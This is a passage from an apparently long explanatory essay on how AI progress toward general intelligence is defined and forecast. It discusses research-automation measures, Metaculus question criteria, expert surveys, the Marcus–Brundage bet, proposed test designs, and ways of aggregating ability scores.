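| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | An unreleased model | Lean, for many of them |
| Enzyme system | Anthropic's biologists | Claude, though Mestre questions how independently | Anthropic's laboratory |
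| Vaults | Anthropic's researchers | Claude and the researchers | Anthropic's laboratory |

Neither biology paper had passed peer review when Anthropic announced it. In every row, people or a company also decided what was worth investigating.

### Can AI do AI research?

AI research requires someone to choose a question, write the software, run experiments and decide what the results mean. Much of this is programming with measurable results, which suits language models well, and AI companies have a strong incentive to train their models for it. A system could therefore become excellent at AI research but remain poor at running a shop. It would still matter, because it might help build a general system.

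*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents had no published answer to copy. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

Judges rarely know a question this well, which makes their assessments valuable. But they may favour their own approach, and the study covers only two cases. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time, so two failures can't rule out a fairly high success rate. The study shows more clearly that an agent can finish the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

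OpenAI and Anthropic report more progress, by their own measurements. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

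Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Those models would inflate the index if they applied too loose a definition of "leads". The rise would be more convincing if outside researchers found a similar one when they rated a sample of the same work without knowing its date.

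Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that research has sped up much. If Claude did that share instantly and without supervision, and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast this way, Claude would have to do 90% of the work. Claude may also help with the parts it doesn't lead, but we can't tell how much from the index alone.

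### Milestones that researchers named in 2025

In August and September 2025, before most of these results, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked the researchers which milestones might indicate that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

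In 22 of the interviews, participants discussed milestones or other evidence. Coding ability came up eight times, and "existence proofs", meaning demonstrations that a system can do some research alone, even if unreliably, came up five times. Growth in productivity and a large "uplift" in what each researcher can do came up three times each. These counts are not a poll of the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations, and Field alone sorted the answers into categories.

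| Milestone | Proposed by | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and programming contests | Researcher at a leading AI company | Met by the time of the interviews |
| A 40-hour time horizon | The same researcher | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor | Volume reached, correctness not shown |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model almost unaided | Nonprofit researcher | Not shown by the companies' measures |
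| Making AI researchers ten times as productive | The same nonprofit researcher | Not shown |
| A new training method that works at large scale | PhD student | Not shown by the companies' measures |
| The most advanced systems used only internally | Forecasting researcher | Partly met |
| Similar ability across different fields | Startup founder | Not met |

AI results in mathematics have gone beyond what the interviewees asked for. Some interviewees mentioned contests, where the organisers know the answers, and models have since resolved open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls these results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to mathematics. They don't show that AI can improve AI, which was the point of the interviews.

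AI may also reach the 40-hour horizon roughly on time. The researcher who proposed it guessed that it would take five more doublings at about four months each, which would be spring 2027. The PhD student expected AI to find a much more efficient way of training models within one or two years, or by September 2027 at the latest.

The forecasting researcher was looking for many advanced systems that companies kept to themselves. OpenAI's use of an unreleased model for its Navier–Stokes result and the 722 manuscripts is a weak example, because it involves only one model and OpenAI described that model publicly.

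Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI. A few thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily generate plenty of both. The study by Kirgis and colleagues fits this distinction, because the agents handled the engineering but did not produce a result the authors would accept. An interviewee at a large technology company proposed testing models directly by having them judge research ideas in an area they had not been trained on.

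The coding milestone shows how precise wording can miss what its author cared about. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its own software in May 2026, which must far exceed 10,000 lines. But people could have reviewed and corrected that code, and the professor was thinking of a model that could rewrite most of PyTorch, a large software library for building AI systems. The forecasting researcher saw the same problem with "red lines", limits that should trigger a response from governments or companies, and said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger it stands for.

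## How have forecasters defined and tracked the thresholds?

Forecasters accept the same trade-off when they write questions about AI, because someone must be able to apply the wording years later without dispute. The written rules for settling a question are called its *resolution criteria*.

Two of the best-known questions about general AI are on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, which it scores for accuracy and combines into one forecast (The Decoder). Anthony (2020) set the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The harder one concerns the "first general AI system". An older version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* (Metaculus). In both cases, the criteria determine the outcome regardless of the title.

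### Two questions, clause by clause

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* contains a copy of the harder question's text from March 2026. Both questions require a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
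| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | An average of 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
| Game or physical task | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari |
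| Unity | Can explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game | Can explain its answers or name objects while building the car |

The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, no longer runs, so Metaculus's staff had to decide what its silver medal would have required. They chose an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in earlier contests had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. These test whether a chatbot can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In the harder Metaculus question, the judges must also try to unmask the computer by asking questions that favour people.

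Short Turing tests are much easier to pass than long ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes five-minute tests of GPT-4.5 in which judges took the model for the human more often than not. A two-hour test gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, or to teach the other party something and check whether it was learned.

The SAT clause limits the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams and requires the system to read the questions from images of the pages. The exam itself looks trivial for models that now solve research problems, but AI companies train on huge collections of web text and don't publish counts of the SAT exams in them. A model could easily have the required ability without anyone outside the company being able to confirm that it met the clause.

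Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. A program that presses buttons at random almost never scores, so it gets little feedback to learn from. The time limit makes the clause more demanding, because 100 hours of play is only two and a half working weeks for a person and a tiny fraction of the practice OpenAI Five had. However, the limit applies only to play, and a language model may have been trained on several complete guides to the game.

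The model car task replaces the game with something much closer to the coffee test. The system must assemble a hobbyist's Ferrari 312 T4 kit, or an equivalent, using suitable robot arms and instructions written for people. The kit need not be new to the system, and one success is enough. A robot that succeeded in 10% of attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a company willing to keep trying could pass with a very unreliable machine.

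### Why one system must do everything

The unity clause prevents a company from passing by putting four narrow programs behind one menu. Matuschak, who considers GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", reproduces the clause from the harder question. That version counts a system as unified if it is integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while building the car.

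Critics object that most of the tests involve narrow skills, and that a system could have all of these skills without being able to learn anything else. Defenders reply that a single system that could do four such different things without special training for each could almost certainly do many others. The defenders have the better argument if nobody trained the system for the tests. But Metaculus has published the tests, so a developer could train one large network on all four and still satisfy the unity clause.

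The clause is also hard to apply to current products. A language model may call a separate program to control a robot's arm and then describe what the arm did. The model would be reporting on the assembly, as the clause requires, but the other program would have carried it out. The staff would have to decide whether that is one system using a tool or two systems with a shared interface.

Some forecasters already expect the harder question to resolve too easily. In Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the probability of "yes" at 76%. Only seven people had traded, and the market's creator will decide the outcome based on whether they feel comfortable using the term "AGI" for the system that meets Metaculus' criteria.

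### How the dates have moved

Both questions were still open on 26 October 2026. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively think there is a 50% chance that a system will have passed.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
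| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Forecast timelines for general AI have shortened less steadily than is usually claimed. In early 2020, forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2051. The Decoder later reported a median forecast of January 2026, but that month passed without a system meeting the criteria. One missed median is weak evidence against the forecasters, because they had put half the probability on later dates.

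The Metaculus median was April 2027 in August 2025, and it then moved later about as fast as time passed. In the eight months between October 2025 and the Metaculus list of June 2026, for example, it moved eight months later. Then, in the three months after 26 July, it moved almost a year closer, and the median for the harder question moved almost two years closer. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in that period may be part of the reason.

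In the October forecast for weakly general AI, a quarter of the probability fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasts may have been out of date. Others may have come from people who believed that an existing system could pass but that nobody had run the tests or claimed the result, in which case part of the uncertainty is about testing and reporting.

Other markets can give different years without contradicting these medians. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the harder question's criteria, has shown an "expected" year of 2036. That figure is an average, and a small chance of a date late in the century raises an average far more than a median.

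### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at AI conferences about individual tasks as well as general AI. Katja Grace and colleagues drew up 32 tasks for the first survey, in 2016. Some, such as translating text or writing a high-school essay, need only a computer. Others need a body, such as folding laundry, assembling a Lego set or running five kilometres on two legs faster than the best human runners. A later survey added wiring a new house.

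A list of specific tasks shows where researchers' expectations were wrong. In 2016, their median forecasts were that machines would fold laundry by about 2022 and write high-school essays by 2026. Language models were writing passable essays several years early, while robots still fold laundry slowly and unreliably. The exact wording of several tasks also excludes some famous results.

| Task | Position in autumn 2026 |
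|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay | Met |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | Not shown; AlphaGo Zero's first run took 4.9 million games |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | Partly met; people still chose the problems |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop's employee | Not met; Figure's robot failed many attempts at towels |
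| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose robot hardware | Not shown |
| Wire a new house | Not shown |

The two broad questions produced a much stranger result, with median forecasts 69 years apart. *High-level machine intelligence* would exist when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* would be possible when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The newest results Sarma and colleagues had in early 2026 came from the 2023 survey, where the median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

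An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. That can't be the whole explanation, because respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

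Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The most plausible explanation is that the words bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a list of problems to solve, while "every occupation" may suggest nurses, judges and plumbers dealing with awkward cases. Sarma and colleagues also report that changing the wording but not the definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

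Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for every task moved 13 years closer, and the one for every occupation moved 48 years closer. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. A forecast that can move almost half a century in a year was never precise, but the direction of the change still shows that researchers were surprised.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts and compares their forecasts with those of *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that only matched typical lawyers, accountants and editors would not qualify, nor would one that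 surpassed the best professionals in all but one of the occupations covered.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. People often quote those years without the condition. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of

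0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

This person would reach 50% only some years after 2050. (Medians from a group don't combine this neatly, since different people may have given the middle answer to each question.)

The median for Metaculus's harder question is about 20 years earlier than the panel's. The definitions explain part of the difference, because passing four tests once is far easier than outdoing strong professionals in hundreds of occupations. However, the Metaculus question is harder in one respect, since it includes the model car while the panel's definition leaves out physical work. Metaculus forecasters are also a self-selected group, and many probably follow AI news closely. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, the same data and a shared definition still disagree widely about timelines.

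So far, the panel's experts seem to have been too cautious in the short term. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research …* (2026), the institute acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts of time horizons have become especially hard to score because METR's measurements have a 16-hour limit. METR can show that a forecast of eight hours was too low, but it can't yet show whether a forecast of 30 or 100 hours was closer. An expert who underestimated progress on METR's software tasks might still be right about 2050, since the definition covers many occupations unlike software work.

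### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a bet that will end on 31 December 2027. Gary Marcus is the cognitive scientist who proposed the test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They took ten tasks from two of Marcus's essays:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
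- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize
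- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

If judges decide that AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning (20/22) to break even on average, although people also make public bets to draw attention to a disagreement.

Because Brundage needs eight tasks to win, AI would have to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery even if it managed all seven of the other tasks. Readers of the announcement noticed that almost no human could do these three, so Brundage could lose the bet even if a system matched ordinary people at everything. He could win with several specialised systems, since the terms don't require one system to do all the tasks. One reader suggested that a program like AlphaFold, which predicts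 the shapes of proteins, might supply the discovery.

The bet is still open. The ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging for the task about new games, and the hundreds of manuscripts with Lean proofs suggest that software-checkable mathematics is within reach. But neither shows that a model can complete the corresponding task, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most commercial ones, and the mathematical task covers arbitrary proofs from the literature rather than proofs selected to suit the model.

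Readers also found gaps in the wording. One complained that a single brief without invented cases might be a fluke, and another that 10,000 lines of code could describe anything from a simple website to the core of an operating system. When asked about ambiguous films, Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion. That discretion protects both men from silly outcomes, but it makes the bet harder for others to forecast, because they have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology.

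### A book by Racter

If someone in 1980 had asked when a computer would first write a published book, the answer would have been 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* appeared under the name of a program called Racter. Its 120 pages contain poems, aphorisms and imagined conversations, including a passage about a skipping jackal watching an aloof crow. The sentences are grammatical but don't develop a point. A publisher would probably have rejected the book from a human author, and people bought it because a computer had written it.

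This is clearly a degenerate solution. The imagined forecaster wanted to know when a machine could develop an idea over many pages and hold a reader's interest. Publication is usually good evidence that a person can do this, since publishers reject most manuscripts, but Racter's writing could be published for its novelty instead.

Thresholds such as "an AI does this for the first time" are especially easy to meet without the capability they are meant to show. Programs fooled some people in conversation as early as the 1960s, mainly because those people did not know what to ask. A program could make an "unsupervised contribution to open-source software" by correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation. A better threshold for an AI-written novel would exclude sales or prizes due to the author being a machine, and would require critics to compare it with ordinary novels without knowing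 who wrote which.

Current forecasts about AI songs have a similar problem. In June 2026 Metaculus gave a 61.6% chance that an "AI created" song would enter the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, before 2027. The term could cover a song that software generated from one sentence, a human composition with an artificial voice, or a track in which a producer used a few generated drum loops. Someone considering a closely related question about the top 20 said their estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on the judging criteria.

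Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus question on weakly general AI but added that "industry experts" had to agree. One trader bet against it because of two Metaculus requirements, that the system play Montezuma's Revenge and that it be unified. A commenter refused to bet, saying that such experts are biased and that the market's creator should have defined the threshold.

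A carefully worded forecast can rule out one shortcut and miss another. One forecaster predicted that AI would not yet play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old. The AI could have no special training and only a generic harness. By August 2026 the forecaster considered the prediction already falsified, because Claude Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the conditions didn't address published guides to the game.

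Wording can also fail in the opposite way, by making a threshold harder to meet as AI improves. Suppose the threshold is that an AI system can handle 40% of the open requests on a set of software projects. There are 1,000 requests, and the system can handle 300, or 30%. The projects then use it to close those 300. A better system can handle the same 300 and another 100 of the original requests. It would score 40% on the original list, but it scores 14% on the 700 requests that are still open. Freezing the original list would fix this, but only until the answers appeared in the training data of later models.

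### Writing a threshold for manufacturing

Good forecasting questions take a lot of work to write and settle. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that earlier attempts to automate this work relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices. Forecasters can check tomorrow's temperature with a thermometer, but they have no such simple test for "AI can manufacture a product", because FANUC's robots arguably did this years ago, while perhaps no system has done it in the sense most people intend.

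Here is one way to make it resolvable. The numbers are only suggestions, and each rule closes a particular shortcut.

| What to fix | Rule | Shortcut it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Ten drawn by lot from a secret list of 100, with 500 units of each | Engineering for one known product |
| Preparation | One system, which its developers may not change after the draw | Building a narrow system for each product |
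| Human help | People follow instructions and answer questions about their own machines and materials | Leaving the design and diagnosis to suppliers |
| Budget | $300,000 and six months per product, including computing | Paying for endless attempts |
| Success rate | No failures among 60 units tested, for at least eight of the ten products | Passing through luck |
| Judge | An independent laboratory and three engineers with access to every message | Letting the developer mark its own work |

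Each product needs a brief with measurable requirements. The brief for the kettle might require that it hold a litre, that a person with a weak grip can lift and pour it, and that it survive 1,000 boilings. The judges should reject an existing kettle with a new label, so the brief has to include at least one requirement that no product on sale meets. A team of human engineers should first make a few items from the list within the same budget, to confirm that the task is possible.

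The rule on preparation still lets the system learn. It can keep notes, run trials and use what went wrong with the kettle when it designs a bicycle lock, but its developers can't retrain it or write it a program for designing locks.

Human help is the hardest item to define. Suppose the first lids come out warped. If the system asks the moulding company for the temperature of the mould and works out that the plastic is cooling unevenly, it has found the fault itself. But if the company's technician points out, without being asked, that the wall is too thin and sends a corrected drawing, the technician has found the fault. Technicians would normally do this, so suppliers would have to agree beforehand to answer only what the system asks. This would make the test a little less realistic, but the system would no longer get credit for the technician's experience.

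The figure of 60 units comes from a short calculation. If 5% of the kettles were defective, the chance of finding no defect among 60 chosen at random would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

A batch with that many defects would therefore fail more than 95% of the time. The requirement of eight products in ten does similar work for the system as a whole. If it had a 50% chance with each product, and the chances were independent, it would get at least eight right with probability

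(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

A system with a 90% chance of success on each product would pass about 93% of the time. The rule allows some failures but still separates a system that usually succeeds from one that succeeds half the time.

Repeated attempts would undo this, because a developer with a 5.5% chance of passing each time would have about a 43% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Developers should therefore have to register each attempt before the draw, and the question's rules should allow only one attempt per system and require failures to be published.

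The finished question might read: "Before 1 January 2031, will one AI system, in a single registered attempt under the rules above, deliver at least eight of ten randomly drawn products that pass independent testing?" It also needs a rule for what happens if nobody holds the test, since the products alone could cost $3 million. If the question resolves as "no" in that case, forecasters have to estimate whether anyone will pay for a test as well as whether AI could pass it. Cancelling the question instead would tie the forecast more closely to AI's ability, but forecasters could wait years and receive no score. A sponsor who committed the money in advance would solve both problems.

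The significance of a pass would still depend on which 100 products were on the list. If they were all moulded plastic household goods, a system could pass with rather narrow skills. A list that also included a child's winter coat, a water pump and a wheelchair would require knowledge of textiles, motors and safety law. Even a system that passed this broader test would fall far short of Cotra's self-sufficient AI, because people would still do the physical work and run the factories it hired.

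## Can several signs be combined into a warning?

No single indicator covers enough abilities. A system that could design a kettle, a winter coat and a wheelchair might still be poor at teaching a child to read. Researchers have therefore tried combining several indicators by placing systems on a grid, adding up scores from many tests, and mapping which abilities make others possible.

### Depth and breadth on one grid

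Morris and colleagues separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks it does that well). Their "Levels of AGI" grid has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The examples are theirs and mostly date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
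| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

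The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill, so its written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. Deep Blue is easy to place because it played chess at the highest level and did nothing else. Placing a language model requires grading it on many cognitive tasks and finding the level it reaches on most of them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other things, including mathematics, so its overall level was "Emerging AGI".

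Suppose a newer system attempts 100 tasks. It reaches the 95th percentile on 40 of them, the 60th on 15 and the 20th on 45. It is competent or better at 55 tasks, which makes it a "Competent AGI" if it can also learn new skills, an ability Morris and colleagues consider essential. If it fell below competent on six of the 15 middle tasks, it would drop to "Emerging". But it could get much worse at the 45 weak tasks and keep its rating. The rule therefore rests on the assumption that being good at most tasks is enough, however bad the system is at the rest.

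The result also depends on the list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can place systems unambiguously without a standard list. GPT-6 Astra might count as Expert on a list full of mathematics and programming, but might not reach Competent on one full of the 3D design and video jobs that AI agents usually fail. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes current AI as "very jagged", superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He thinks calling such a model AGI usefully stresses how much more general it is than older systems, but confuses people who take the term to mean better than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

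The grid does help people compare definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work. Morris and colleagues match this definition to "Exceptional AGI", two levels above where they place most other definitions.

### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory from over a century of mental tests, by analysing which results tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

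| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the name of someone met yesterday or a format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed because it read, wrote and calculated quickly but was slow with images and sound. In memory retrieval, both models produced ideas and words fluently but got no points for avoiding invented facts, which was tested with questions such as one about Napoleon's strategy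 in South Africa, where he never fought.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps. They note that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that the models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them. The exception is memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

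In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model, because the definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders could reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that graders must still choose how to adapt human tests to machines and what memory a model may use.

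Astra's score might differ by several points depending on whether the grader allows workarounds for missing long-term memory. A model can seem to remember last week's conversation if its harness puts the whole transcript back into its context. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strong working memory to make up for missing long-term storage, and argue that they fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

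The definition leaves out physical skill, which is disputed for robots too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains that the human theory includes but the definition omits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a different score, which gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. A system without a body that scored 90% in each kind of reasoning would get 45% overall.

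### Why an average can mislead

The same 45% can also come from very different sets of abilities. Here are three invented systems, each scored in ten equally weighted domains.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% in all ten | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 80% in five, 10% in five | 45% | 28% | 10% |
| 90% in five, 0% in five | 45% | 0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Ten extra points in mathematics raise the mean as much as ten in memory, even for a system that has no memory at all. Hendrycks and colleagues use this mean but warn against relying on it. They write that a system could score 90% in total with zero for memory storage, and would then be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'".

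The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Using it implies that abilities work together, so that losing one completely makes the others useless. Doubling any score has the same effect on the result, so going from 10% to 20% helps as much as going from 40% to 80%. Using the lowest score instead is stricter still, because only the weakest ability then matters.

The geometric mean can give too much weight to a zero. A deaf person might score zero in auditory processing, which would put their general intelligence at zero. That is absurd. Deaf people can often read what they can't hear. The geometric mean suits an ability only if nothing else can replace it, which is more plausible for memory than for hearing.

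Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing one mean. He uses a family of them,

*M*(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10 ]^(1/*p*)

where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and lower values of *p* punish weaknesses even more. Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with arithmetic means that he gives as 27% and 58%. (The published scores for GPT-5 add up to 57.)

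These results depend on how Fourati treats zeros. He replaces each one with a millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole geometric mean zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but using a hundredth instead would give about 39%. He also argues that his 24% fits GPT-5's low scores on ARC-AGI-2 better than 58% does. That is weak support, because models have since passed 90% on those puzzles, which don't test long-term memory.

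Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This is sensible, since a reader who sees the zero for memory can decide how much it matters for a particular job. But the ten scores alone don't show which weak ability limits the others.

### Abilities that unlock other abilities

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find the AI capabilities that matter most. A *canary*, named after the birds that warned coal miners of dangerous air, is a capability that would unlock many others, so its arrival gives early warning of them.

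Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts to predict dates. These surveys show that experts disagree, but not why or what would change their minds. Metaculus medians have the same limitation. Other projects track many measures of progress without identifying which ones people should watch most closely.

The method starts with an event that people want to be warned about. Researchers ask experts which milestones lead to it, draw an arrow from each milestone to those that depend on it, and look for milestones that support many others. Suppose the event is an AI system managing a shop, and the experts name five milestones: remembering events for months, recognising stock on camera, forecasting sales, negotiating with suppliers and training staff. If forecasting, negotiating and training all depend on memory, but only forecasting depends on recognising stock, then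 memory is the best canary, or early warning sign, because it has three arrows leading from it and recognising stock has one.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone applied it to high-level machine intelligence, the milestone AI Impacts uses in its surveys. They found three candidate canaries: flexible memory, the ability to posit unobservables, and representations that allow variable binding. They drew the map by themselves, so it reflects two people's judgement about which capabilities depend on which others. A larger group might have mapped the dependencies differently and identified different canaries.

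A map showing which abilities depend on others can seriously mislead if one of its arrows is wrong. Early researchers in effect drew a wrong arrow when they assumed that winning at chess required general reasoning. Any map based on how people acquire abilities could contain similar mistakes.

*Variable binding* means keeping track of what fills each role in a pattern. Someone who understands "Anna paid Ben" can replace the names with any others without confusing who paid. AI seems largely to have acquired this ability. Astra resolved five of Bloom's conjectures with proofs that Lean accepted. A long proof may contain dozens of variables, and Lean rejects it if mixing them up breaks a step. The model can clearly use variables, although a correct proof doesn't show how it represents them internally.

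*Flexible memory* means storing what one has learned and using it later in a new situation. GPT-5 had almost no lasting memory of this kind. Astra scored far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning, so it can use memory well within a session. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that this learning "dies with the run". A system that kept improving at a job for months would be much stronger evidence of flexible memory.

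*Positing unobservables* means explaining what we see by proposing something we can't see, such as gravity or another person's intentions. Astra does this in a limited way when it works out the hidden rules and goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The game's designer made sure that those rules existed and that people could find them, whereas a scientist who proposes a new particle has no such assurance. The biological discoveries that Anthropic announced in 2026 involved finding new patterns and proteins, and did not require proposing a new kind of hidden cause.

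The candidates still look well chosen, since flexible memory in particular seems to limit what current systems can do. But they have been less useful as warnings. Language models appear to have improved at variable binding gradually, while also improving at mathematics and programming, the abilities it was supposed to unlock. There was no clear moment when people could have said that models had acquired variable binding and that those abilities would follow.

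Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings to start public debate while people could still influence how companies developed and used AI. This only works if people respond to a warning when it comes.

### No fire alarm

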